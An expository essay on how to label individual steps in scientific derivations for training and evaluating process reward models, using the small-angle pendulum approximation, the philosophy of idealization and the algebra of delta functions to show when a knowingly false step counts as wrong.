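# What counts as a wrong step when scientific reasoning relies on approximation and heuristics

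## What is a step label, and why does approximation make it hard to assign?

A large language model usually writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers a mathematics or physics problem. Developers can grade the answer or grade the reasoning piece by piece. A step is a segment of the written derivation that a grader judges as a unit, and a step label is the mark that a person or program gives it, which can be correct, incorrect or sometimes something in between. Most early work on step labels dealt with school and competition mathematics, where a line either follows from the lines above it or does not.

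Steps are harder to label in the sciences. A competent derivation in physics or engineering often contains a line that the writer knows is literally false, such as "the surface has no friction" or "the small term equals zero." It is far from obvious whether such a line should be labeled incorrect, but anyone labeling hundreds of thousands of steps has to decide.

### Cutting up a solution

Before labeling a step, someone has to decide where it starts and ends, usually by using line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a paper on having several models examine one piece of reasoning, the vast majority of published work starts a new step at every double line break.

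This is easy to do, but the cuts often land in odd places. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution in which the words introducing an equation form one step and the equation itself forms the next, so neither step gives a judge much to evaluate. *STEPWISER* instead has a language model divide solutions by purpose, starting a new chunk when the objective changes, say from solving for a variable to checking the answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 labelled solutions to mathematics problems, also used a model to redo the line breaks, and found that it altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases. *TRACES* (2026) lists four families of methods for splitting up reasoning and reports no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

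When a solution uses an approximation, the way it is divided into steps can change the label. Suppose a solver writes "the swing is small" on one line and replaces a complicated expression with a simple one on the next. If the two lines are treated as one step, that step contains both the assumption and its use. If each line is a separate step, the labeller has to decide whether the assumption in the first justifies the replacement in the second.

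### What the labels are for

Step labels can be used to evaluate models. ProcessBench requires a model to identify the earliest wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none, and checks its answer against labels from human experts.

Developers also use step labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. A PRM can then choose among solutions. Lightman and colleagues had a language model write many solutions to each problem, multiplied together the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct, and kept the solution with the highest product. The chosen solutions had the right final answer on 78.2% of a sample of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use the scores to find the weakest step and have the model rewrite everything from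 there on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the scores for training in *Math-Shepherd*, giving a model a reward at the end of every step it wrote. Deng and colleagues still describe reliable step labels as a central bottleneck.

The alternative is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. Outcome rewards are easy to compute, because a program can compare a number with a key, but they give a sound derivation the same score as one with two mistakes that cancel. On hard problems, solutions with correct final answers often contain a wrong step. The experts who labelled ProcessBench found one in 51.8% of correct-answer solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that rewarding answers alone produced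 about as many right answers as supervising the steps did, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning.

In one respect, though, approximation is easier to handle with outcome rewards than with step labels. The writer of a numerical answer key can specify how much error is acceptable, such as 1%, but a step in the middle of a derivation comes with no such tolerance.

### Where the labels come from

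Human annotators are the oldest source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous cases, such as a step that was subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that was technically valid. The labellers produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, a scale few groups can afford.

Wang and colleagues labeled steps without annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure that potential, they took the solution up to and including the step, had a model finish it several times (eight, in their case), and counted how many of the continuations, or rollouts, reached the accepted answer. The result is a rollout label. If three of eight continuations succeed, the "soft" label is 3/8, and the "hard" label is "correct" because one success is enough.

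Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that a rollout label estimates the chance of future success, not the correctness of the current step. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may make mistakes after a good one. Xiong and colleagues also point out that the hard label treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. They propose comparing the success rate before and after the step.

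The third common source of step labels is a language model that reads the solution and judges each step. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from each of the three sources and tested them on ProcessBench, scoring each PRM by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. With 860,000 samples, the score was 46.5 when a judge model labelled them and 40.1 when rollouts did. Only the last two scores are directly comparable, because the human labels belong to a different set of solutions. More computation does not seem to make rollout labels reliable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that they correlate poorly with human labels, however capable the model and however many continuations it samples.

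A newer source of step labels is the proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each proof step in both prose and the formal language Lean, then labelled the prose according to whether Lean accepted the formal version. This produced about 152,000 labelled steps without human annotation.

### Stopping at the first mistake

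Whatever the source, labellers commonly follow the earliest-error rule, under which they label only the first wrong step and leave the status of later steps open. Zheng and colleagues explain why with an example in which a solver miscalculates and writes x = 2 instead of x = 3. The next lines apply the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong number. One could call them correct because each follows from the line before, or incorrect because they depend on a false value and don't help solve the problem. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls such a line an "accumulation error", meaning a logically valid step with at least one incorrect premise. Most datasets avoid having to use this category by ending their labels at the first error.

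Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake for more practical reasons. This simplified the comparison with outcome supervision and kept labelling costs down. Research groups treat the steps after the first mistake in different ways. Uesato and colleagues mark everything from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, as do Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues delete the later steps from their training data.

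All of this assumes that a false premise is a mistake. In a scientific derivation, the false premise may be a deliberate approximation. It tends to come near the beginning, and nearly every later step follows validly from it. If a labeller marks the approximation wrong, those later steps have no clear status, however skilful they are.

### The period of a pendulum

A standard problem from first-year physics shows the difficulty. A weight hangs from a fixed point on a light rod of length L. Someone pulls it aside to an angle θ₀, called the amplitude, and lets go. How long does one full swing take?

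Newton's second law gives the equation of motion

θ″ + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle from the vertical in radians, θ″ its second derivative in time, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The sine makes the equation awkward, and no formula in elementary functions solves it. So textbooks replace sin θ by θ. The equation becomes θ″ + (g/L) θ = 0, which describes simple harmonic motion, and the period comes out at once as

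T₀ = 2π√(L/g).

The amplitude has dropped out. On this account a pendulum takes the same time over a wide swing as over a narrow one.

It does not. As Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, show, conservation of energy leads to an exact expression for the true period T, an integral that a computer evaluates easily. Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, writes it as a series in x = sin(θ₀/2):

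T/T₀ = 1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + …

Every term is positive, so T₀ is too short at every amplitude above zero, by an amount that depends on the amplitude. The last column of the table below gives the true period of a one-metre pendulum with g = 9.81 m/s², for which T₀ is 2.006 seconds.

| Amplitude | θ exceeds sin θ by | True period exceeds T₀ by | True period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.010 s |
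| 15° | 1.2% | 0.4% | 2.015 s |
| 30° | 4.7% | 1.7% | 2.041 s |
| 60° | 21% | 7% | 2.153 s |
| 90° | 57% | 18% | 2.368 s |

The error in the line is considerably larger than the error in the answer, because the pendulum spends much of each swing at angles smaller than the amplitude. A labeller who looked only at the line would overestimate how much it affects the answer.

The same written line, "replace sin θ by θ", can lead to a correct answer in one problem and a wrong answer in another. Suppose a student must find the period of the one-metre pendulum to two significant figures. For a release from 10°, the approximation and the exact formula both give 2.0 seconds. For a release from 60°, the approximation still gives 2.0 seconds, but the correct answer is 2.2.

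Whether the approximation is acceptable depends on the accuracy required as well as the angle. Suppose a clockmaker uses T₀ to set the length of a pendulum that swings with an amplitude of 10°. The clock loses about two and three-quarter minutes a day, while the approximate formula predicts no loss. Lima and Arun note that the pendulums of antique astronomical clocks swung through less than 1.5°, which brings the loss under four seconds a day. They also calculate that in a physics class, keeping the error below 0.1%, typical for a stopwatch, requires an amplitude under 7°.

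*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how a physical scene will unfold, includes a harsher case. One of its tests releases two pendulums of equal length from 15° and 30°. The wider swing should take about 1.3% longer. T₀ is within 2% of the true period for each pendulum, but it makes the two periods equal because it leaves out the effect being tested. A model that produced equal periods would score zero on one of the test's two measures.

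### Four complaints

A labeller might mark the line wrong for any of four reasons: the statement is false, the assumption behind it is unstated, that assumption is unjustified here, or the error exceeds what the question allows. A bad step in ordinary arithmetic tends to have several of these faults at once, but in the pendulum example one can occur without the others.

Falsity is the simplest to establish. The equation sin θ = θ holds only at θ = 0, and a proof assistant would reject it for any other angle. But it is as false at 10° as at 60°, so a labeller who goes by falsity alone must mark the step wrong for both students and in the textbook. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as a "major mistake" if the information in it was incorrect, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. The step taken by the student with the 10° pendulum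 meets the first condition, even though the student is one line away from the correct answer.

The complaint about an unstated assumption is about how the solution is written. A solution that replaces sin θ with θ without mentioning small angles has left something out, and adding "assuming small angles" fixes the omission. Adding the same phrase to the 60° solution would still leave its answer 7% off. How much a solver must state also depends on the reader. *Grading the Unspoken* (2026), which deals with quantum field theory and string theory, observes that experts in those fields routinely leave out whole inferences because their colleagues find them obvious. Mathematical datasets already differ on when a missing justification counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues count it only if it affects the validity of the solution, while the Lean-based labels of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues can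 be stricter.

An assumption is unjustified here if the solver has no theorem, error bound, numerical check or accepted fact about the field to support it in this particular problem. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), which trains small models on physics problems, has a category of error that includes applying a principle outside its validity conditions. This complaint differs from the one about excessive error because an unjustified assumption can be accurate enough by luck. For example, a student who must find the period at 40° to within 5% might write down T₀ out of habit. The true period is 3.1% longer, so the answer passes, though the student had no reason to expect that it would. The clockmaker, by contrast, uses a respectable rule of thumb (10° is a small angle) but gets an error too large for a clock. One could reply that a proper justification would have taken the clock into account,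 in which case the two complaints begin to merge.

You can't tell from the derivation alone whether the error exceeds what the question allows. Changing the required precision from two significant figures to four can make a right step wrong, even if the solution stays the same. This is also the only one of the four complaints that a rollout label can detect, and it does so through the answer key. At 60°, continuations that keep the approximation give 2.0 seconds instead of the key's 2.2, so the step is labeled bad. If the key's answer had also been calculated with T₀, the same step would be labeled good.

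So an "incorrect" label on this line could mean four different things, and a model trained on the label would get no information about which one was meant. The next question is which of the four should make a step wrong.

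## Can a statement known to be false be a correct step?

The classic philosophical account of scientific explanation requires true premises, so it would support a labeller who marked steps wrong simply for being false. Much of the later philosophy of science tries to allow some false premises, but philosophers disagree about which ones and why. None of them was writing about how to grade a derivation, but each view implies a test of what makes a step wrong.

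### Deduction from true premises

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a deduction. For example, when a mercury thermometer is put in hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The premises that explain this are laws about how glass and mercury expand, and particular facts, such as that the tube is made of glass. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the conclusion follow logically from the premises, that at least one premise be a general law the deduction needs, and that the premises be both testable and true.

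Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support an explanation's premises. They decided against it because an explanation would then stop being correct when contrary evidence turned up, whereas people would ordinarily say that it had never been correct.

A labeller who adopted these conditions would mark a step wrong if it is false or does not follow from earlier steps. They would therefore mark the pendulum step wrong in both students' work and in the textbook.

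One of Hempel and Oppenheim's own examples also breaks the truth requirement. They say that one can deduce Galileo's law, that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration, from Newton's laws and the Earth's mass and radius. But according to Newton, gravity weakens with height, by about 0.003% at a hundred metres. To get a constant acceleration, the solver has to treat the height as zero compared with the Earth's radius, which is the same kind of false step as in the pendulum problem. Wayne observes in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that almost every explanation physicists accept breaks the requirement.

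One way to keep the requirement is to change what the step asserts. Mäki (2019) argues in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* that it is a mistake to read an idealization as a factual assertion. Someone who idealizes knows from the start that the statement is false, unlike someone who makes an error, who withdraws it on finding out. The writer may mean a different claim that is true. "Sin θ equals θ" could stand for "the difference is negligible for this purpose", which is true for the student with the 10° pendulum and false for the one with the 60° pendulum. Jones similarly holds in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that the limits on where a hypothesis applies are part of its content and keep its idealizations from making it false.

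But the same words can stand for several claims. Mäki also lists "the model applies only to cases where the deviation is negligible", "this makes the mathematics manageable" and "a later version will drop this assumption". The claim about manageable mathematics is true even at 60°, where the answer is wrong. So a labeller can't pass a step just because one reading of it is true. The labeller has to know which claim the writer was making, and Mäki notes that this is seldom clear from the wording.

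### Describing a system badly, or describing another one

"Ignore air resistance" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean that air resistance has little effect on this body's motion, or that we should consider a different body that falls in a vacuum. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses this difference to distinguish two terms that scientists often use interchangeably. An approximation is an inexact description of the system under study, while an idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first.

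Norton's example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through air that resists in proportion to its speed v. The equation of motion is dv/dt = g − kv, where k measures the resistance, and its solution is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small, the first term alone describes the early part of the fall almost exactly, so a solver may write v = gt. If k is 0.1 per second, this formula overstates the speed by 1% after 0.2 seconds and by 58% after ten seconds. The formula is an approximation. It becomes an idealization if the solver introduces a second body, falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true.

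A solver can always go back from the idealization to the approximation by dropping the second system and keeping the formula. The opposite move sometimes fails, particularly when the second system is supposed to be infinite. Norton shows this by stretching a ball of radius 1. If the ball is stretched into a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2 as it lengthens, the same ratio as for an infinite cylinder. If the ball is stretched into an ellipsoid instead, it also approaches an infinite cylinder, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. A solver who writes "it is very long, so treat it as an infinite cylinder" therefore gets the right ratio for the capsule but one that is 15% too low for the ellipsoid.

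In other cases there is no infinite system. If a ball grows evenly in all directions, the ratio of its surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, and this ratio approaches zero. No ball has a ratio of zero, because an infinite ball would need points infinitely far from its centre, and every point in space is a finite distance away.

The order of the steps can also matter. To work out how two colliding molecules rebound, physicists treat them as spheres and must find six velocity components. Conservation of momentum and energy supplies only four equations, and the angle at which the spheres touch supplies the rest. Physicists can get a usable result by calculating the collisions first and then letting the size of the molecules shrink to zero. If they start with molecules of zero size, they can't determine the collisions, because points have no angle of contact.

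So Norton's distinction identifies a mistake that a check for falsity would miss, which is to give the real system a property that belongs only to the imagined one. The pendulum step need not involve this mistake. T₀ is the value that the period approaches as the amplitude shrinks to zero, and the solver can use it without imagining a second system. A pendulum with zero amplitude would be a poor choice of second system, since it hangs still and has no period. A better choice would be a bob guided along a curve called a cycloid, which Christiaan Huygens showed in the seventeenth century takes the same time over swings of any width. The distinction does not separate the 10° student from the 60° student, and Norton doesn't intend it to. He doubts that any single standard of inexactness fits all cases, since an error of 10% can be small in one context and egregious in another.

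### False statements that can be taken out again

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin defended what he called Galilean idealization, in which a scientist simplifies a problem to solve it and can later put the complications back. His main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) examines in detail. In Bohr's model, an electron orbits a nucleus according to Newton's laws of motion. The model treats the nucleus as infinitely heavy, so that it doesn't move, and ignores relativistic corrections to the electron's motion. It still predicted the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, correctly to three figures.

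Physicists could then remove the false assumptions one by one. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and using its real mass changes the predicted constant by only about 0.05%. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity and predicted fine details of the spectrum that Bohr's version had missed. But discrepancies with experiment persisted through many refinements, and physicists eventually abandoned the model, including its orbits, for quantum mechanics.

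A labeller could use Wayne's conditions for a Galilean idealization. The premises must be approximately true of the real system, the conclusion must be close to the truth, and theory must provide a way to correct both, at least in principle. The pendulum step at 10° meets all three conditions. The series for the true period supplies the missing terms at both 10° and 60°, so both students' steps are correctable, and they differ only in whether the error is small.

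Wayne doubts that even Galileo's pendulum passes. The drag on a real bob depends partly on the square of its speed. If a solver adds this drag as a small correction in the usual way, the correction grows without limit over time, but a real pendulum's swing does not. Another technique gives accurate results, but the solver must first assume that the motion stays nearly periodic. Wayne objects that this assumption comes from watching pendulums, not from the equation of motion. The objection seems too strong, since mathematicians have proved error bounds for averaging techniques of this kind.

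Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) use examples from economics in *Deidealization* to raise a more general problem. Factors left out of a model may depend on one another and on the factors already in it, so putting one back can change the rest of the model. Adding detail then means building a new model. They also cite the philosopher Robert Batterman's remark that it is odd to justify an idealization by the prospect of removing it. A label justified this way would depend on a correction that perhaps nobody has made.

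### False statements that make no difference

Michael Strevens defends the use of false premises even when scientists don't plan to replace them with true ones. In his view, a good idealization distorts only things that make no difference to what the scientist wants to explain. His example is Boyle's law, under which the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Textbook derivations of the law often assume that gas molecules never collide with each other, although in ordinary air each one collides billions of times a second.

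The derivation is short. Suppose N molecules of mass m fly around a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed u returns to it every 2L/u seconds. It delivers a momentum of 2mu each time, so it pushes on the wall with an average force of mu²/L. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

P = Nm⟨u²⟩/V,

where P is the pressure, V the volume and ⟨u²⟩ the average of u². The temperature fixes ⟨u²⟩, so PV is constant. Collisions would send individual molecules off in new directions, but they leave the overall spread of velocities unchanged, and the wall receives the same push.

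*Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that scientists often want to explain why a value falls roughly where it does, and that leaving out an influence that affects only the exact value then improves the explanation. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober similarly call an idealization "harmless" if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value.

On these views, a step is wrong if it distorts something that matters to the question. The same false statement can therefore be a correct step in one derivation and a wrong one in another. If molecules never collided, the scent from an open bottle would cross a room in a few hundredths of a second, so ignoring collisions is a wrong step when calculating how quickly smells spread.

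Replacing sin θ with θ is a correct step when calculating a pendulum's period as 2.0 seconds at an amplitude of 10°, because the difference between the two is too small to change that result. At 60° the difference does change the result, so the step is wrong. It is also wrong, however small the error, when the question is which of two amplitudes gives the slower swing, because the approximation gives the same period for both.

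But this test depends on facts the solver may not know. The student who used T₀ at 40° out of habit, and was lucky, would pass it. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, makes a related complaint about research. Scientists often introduce an idealization before they know which features of a system are relevant, so they can't have chosen it on the grounds that what it distorts is irrelevant.

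### Infinite limits

Batterman holds that some false assumptions can't be removed and distort what matters. The standard example is a phase transition, such as water boiling. Physicists describe it with functions that jump or become infinite at a particular temperature. They calculate these functions from a partition function, a sum over all the system's possible states. For a finite number of particles, these functions are always smooth. The jumps and infinities appear only in the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume grow to infinity at constant density.

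A kettle holds about 10²⁵ molecules. Batterman concludes that the explanation of boiling must assume an infinite number, which is false of every kettle. On this view, a false step can be acceptable because the derivation doesn't work without it.

Norton replies that taking a limit is different from assuming an infinite system. He illustrates this with an invented family of functions,

fₙ(x) = (x/L)²ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

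Each function is smooth, but as n grows, the functions approach a well with vertical walls, which is zero for x between −L and L and infinite outside. When n is 1,000, the function is already about two billionths at x = 0.99L and more than 400 million at x = 1.01L. The well describes the functions with large n very accurately, and no one needs a function with infinite n. In the same way, Norton argues, physicists can use the limit of the functions that describe finite amounts of water without imagining an infinite amount. A perfectly sharp jump in a real substance would refute the theory that matter consists of atoms.

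Imagining the infinite system can also introduce errors. Norton proves that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs, unlike any finite chain, can start to move from rest with no cause, which violates the conservation of energy.

Norton seems to be right that the step only has to assert that the functions for 10²⁵ molecules are very close to their limit. That statement is true, and the derivation requires nothing stronger. Luo and Chua also regard Batterman's worry as largely answered. The remaining point is a practical one, that physicists rely on the limit to do the calculation. So a labeller should accept "let the number of particles go to infinity" and look carefully at any later line that relies on a property of infinitely many particles.

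Batterman's defence wouldn't cover the pendulum step, because an exact expression for the period exists and the approximation is a convenience. A labeller who accepted only indispensable falsehoods would have to mark the step wrong even at 10°, and relabel other steps whenever someone found a way to do without the falsehoods in them.

### When the false statements can't be separated

Strevens and McMullin both rely on replacing the false statement with something more accurate and comparing the answers. This comparison can go wrong, even for a pendulum, if the derivation contains more than one false statement.

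Suppose the one-metre rod is uniform and has a fifth of the bob's mass, and someone releases the pendulum from 30°. A solver who writes down T₀ has made two approximations. Treating the rod as weightless makes the calculated period too long, and replacing sin θ with θ makes it too short.

| What the solver corrects | Calculated period |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.006 s |
| Only the sine | 2.041 s |
| Only the mass of the rod | 1.975 s |
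| Both | 2.010 s (true value) |

Either correction alone makes the answer worse. A labeller who tested only the replacement of the sine with θ would conclude that it improved the answer. Still, each approximation has an error of a definite size, and a labeller who calculates these errors can label each approximation separately.

Rice argues that with many scientific models, we cannot correct a single false assumption and compare the result with the original. One of his examples is the lattice gas, a model of fluid flow. Point particles hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid in one of six directions, and when they meet with zero total momentum they turn through 60°. With enough particles, the model reproduces many features of how real fluids flow. Almost everything in it is false, since real fluids have no grid, no point particles and no such rule for collisions. But if we correct one falsehood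 by letting the particles move in any direction, they miss the nodes and the collision rule has nothing to apply to, so there is no version of the model with only that assumption corrected.

His other main example, from biology, is about eiders, ducks that dive for mussels under Arctic sea ice. Diving is most profitable in the middle of their foraging cycle, when the current is slack, but they often dive most at the beginning and end. Heath, Gilchrist and Ydenberg divided a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute intervals. In each interval, a duck could rest on the water, dive or climb onto the ice. The biologists calculated which choices would gain the most energy, allowing for the current and the time that mussels take to digest. Their model matched the ducks' behaviour better than models that considered only the available time or only the profitability of diving.

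To treat the best strategy as the outcome of evolution, models of this type assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction, offspring identical to their parents and constant selection pressures. Rice lists eight such assumptions. Several misrepresent natural selection, the cause the explanation relies on, so Strevens's defence isn't available. The assumptions also work together to let biologists apply theorems about large numbers of random events. In a companion paper, *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice argues that dividing a model into accurate and distorted parts requires three assumptions that the best scientific models typically don't meet.

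Rice therefore judges models as wholes. Physically different systems often show the same large-scale behaviour, a fact that physicists call universality. A model that is false in nearly every detail can explain how a real fluid behaves if both belong to a class of systems that behave alike.

If Rice is right, labels on single steps are ill-defined for some models. A labeller could judge whether the lattice gas as a whole reproduces the flow, but the step "let the particles move in six directions" would be neither correct nor incorrect on its own. More careful or more expert labellers would not help, because there would be no fact for them to find. Any label on that step would reflect a convention or the labeller's taste.

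Rice says this affects many, and perhaps most, of the idealized models that scientists use to explain things, but his evidence is a handful of case studies of uneven strength. Norton's reply applies to his phase transition example. The assumption of an infinite population is easier to isolate than Rice suggests, since population geneticists often work with finite populations and find that chance matters little when population size times selective advantage is much greater than one. The lattice gas is the most convincing case. The pendulum is at the other extreme, and many textbook problems probably resemble it.

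### Falsehood in the service of understanding

Rice defends distorted models because they make explanations possible. Catherine Elgin (not the Elgin who wrote with Sober) and Angela Potochnik emphasize understanding instead. Doyle, Egan and colleagues describe a debate between "non-factivists" such as Elgin, who hold that large departures from the truth need not prevent understanding, and "quasi-factivists", who disagree. Strevens's position is somewhere between the two.

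Much of this debate is about the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law is exactly true only of a gas whose molecules take up no space and exert no forces on each other, and no such gas exists. Still, you can see at a glance from the law that halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure. Potochnik defines an idealization as an assumption that scientists make without regard to whether it is true. She argues that they make such assumptions to help bring out simple patterns, and that they put little effort into removing them later.

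A step would then be wrong if it hid or distorted the pattern that the derivation was supposed to reveal. The exact period of a pendulum is √(L/g) multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the amplitude, so a pendulum four times as long takes exactly twice as long to swing, whether the amplitude is 10° or 60°. Replacing sin θ with θ therefore leads to exactly the right answer, at any amplitude, about how the period depends on length. But the same step would be wrong in a derivation meant to show how the period depends on amplitude, because it leads to the false answer that it doesn't.

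This is an advantage over a test based only on the size of the error. But the criterion is hard to apply when a problem only requires a number, since it's then unclear which pattern the solver is supposed to understand. A false step can also make readers feel they understand something that isn't true.

### Looser ways of checking

Potochnik describes idealizations in science as "unchecked". Luo and Chua argue that physicists check them regularly, and that critics have missed this because they expect a check to compare the model with a complete and accurate description of the world, which nobody has. Luo and Chua think it is enough to show that a model is close to something more realistic in the respects that matter. They use the equation sin θ = θ to argue that what counts as "close enough" depends on the purpose but isn't arbitrary.

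They describe three types of check. The first varies a quantity within a family of models. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

adds two constants to the ideal gas law, a for the forces between molecules and b for the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas law. With the standard constants for nitrogen, the two equations differ by less than 0.1% for a mole of gas at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, and by about 4% if the same gas is squeezed into a quarter of a litre. So the comparison shows where the simpler law is safe, even though the van der Waals equation is itself an idealization.

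The second type of check is to look for the same feature in a different family of models. The first models of black holes relied on an assumption of perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved, without assuming symmetry, that singularities occur under much more general conditions, though they used a different definition of a singularity.

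The third compares predictions with measurements as scientists refine the model. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, but the discrepancy disappeared when Alexis Clairaut carried the same calculation to the next order. Luo and Chua's modern example is less clear-cut. The Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet that physicists also apply to gases, gave 5.2 for a number that describes how a gas behaves near its critical point. Older theories gave 3, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model was only slightly closer than the older theories, so the case for it depends more on the better agreement after later refinements.

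A labeller can therefore test a step by asking whether some check supports it in the range where the solver uses it. If the answer must be correct to two figures, the pendulum step passes at 10° and fails at 60°. The 40° student is harder to judge because physicists know how accurate T₀ is at that angle, but the student didn't consult them. The labeller would have to decide whether a check counts if the solver doesn't know about it.

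Under such a test, a step's label also depends on when the step is judged. Luo and Chua point out that physicists used a series in quantum electrodynamics from 1949 because its predictions were so good, but did not understand why the method worked until the 1970s. Luo and Chua consider the series partly justified from the beginning and better justified later. Hempel and Oppenheim had insisted on truth so that correctness would not change in this way.

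Luo and Chua accept Rice's point that scientists can't always test assumptions individually, and they offer the second and third types of check for those cases. These checks give scientists reasons to trust a heavily distorted model. Measurements can occasionally single out one change to a model, as they did with Clairaut's, but more often they support a prediction or a feature of the model that depends on all its assumptions at once. A labeller could use these checks to mark the whole derivation, much as an outcome reward does, but would have no basis for marking the line in which the particles move in six directions.

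## What justifies an inference that is not mathematically rigorous?

Even when every line of a derivation is acceptable on its own, a line may not follow from the one before it. Mathematicians avoid this by using rules of inference that never lead from true statements to a false one. Physicists often take steps that no known rule of this kind covers, such as swapping the order of two limits, and their answers are often right. A labeller therefore needs to know what else can justify such a step.

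Davey (2001), in *Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary In Physics?*, argues that physicists may use concepts that are ill-defined by mathematicians' standards, provided they restrict the arguments in which those concepts appear. The restrictions let them ignore calculations that might produce contradictions. Davey argues that these restrictions need not be ad hoc ways to protect a bad theory from calculations that would expose its faults, and that physicists can sometimes justify them by considering why mathematics applies to the physical world at all.

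### The delta function

Paul Dirac's delta function, written δ(x), shows why restrictions matter. Physicists use it for anything concentrated at a point, such as the charge of an electron. It is zero everywhere except at x = 0, yet the area under it is 1. No ordinary function has both properties, because a function that is zero everywhere but at one point has no area under it. What makes δ useful is that it picks out the value of another function at zero:

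∫ δ(x) f(x) dx = f(0).

It follows that xδ(x) = 0, since x is zero at the only place where δ isn't. Gsponer (2008), in *The sequence of ideas in a re-discovery of the Colombeau algebras*, shows what happens if we now apply ordinary algebra without restriction:

(1/x · x) · δ = 1 · δ = δ, but 1/x · (x · δ) = 1/x · 0 = 0.

The two calculations differ only in where the brackets go. Together they imply that δ is zero, so that the electron has no charge.

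*New ideas about multiplication of tensorial distributions* (2009) derives a second contradiction from the step function H(x), which is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its derivative is δ. Squaring or cubing 0 and 1 leaves them unchanged, so H = H² = H³. Differentiating H = H² gives δ = 2Hδ, and differentiating H = H³ gives δ = 3H²δ = 3Hδ. Then Hδ is both a half and a third of δ, which again forces δ to be zero.

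A physicist can run into this second problem in an ordinary calculation. The charge on a metal surface sits in a very thin layer, and the electric field jumps across that layer from zero to its full value. The outward force is found by multiplying the charge (a delta function, δ) by the field (a step function, H). The correct force is half the charge times the full field, as the calculation with the square implies. The calculation with the cube gives a third. Replacing the sudden jump with a steep, smooth rise shows which step fails. During the rise, H takes values such as ½, where H² is not equal to H, and all the charge lies in that narrow region. The mistake is to write Hδ in place of H²δ, even though for the sudden jump H² = H everywhere except at a single point.

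Laurent Schwartz later gave the delta function a rigorous basis in his theory of distributions, which treats δ as a rule that takes a smooth function f and returns f(0). But in 1954 he also proved that no product defined for all distributions can have all four of these properties: it is associative, it keeps 1 as the identity, it obeys the usual rule for differentiating a product, and it agrees with ordinary multiplication for continuous functions (as stated in Dias, Jorge and Prata, 2023, *An existence and uniqueness result about algebras of Schwartz distributions*).

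Mathematicians have given up different properties in order to multiply distributions. Dias and colleagues study a smaller collection of distributions, with products in which the order of multiplication matters. In one such product, Hδ = 0 and δH = δ. Jean-François Colombeau kept all the distributions and made the order irrelevant, but required his product to match ordinary multiplication only for smooth functions. As Gsponer remarks, one can't know in advance which properties to keep. A labeller checking the line "Hδ = δ/2" can therefore choose from several conflicting sets of rules.

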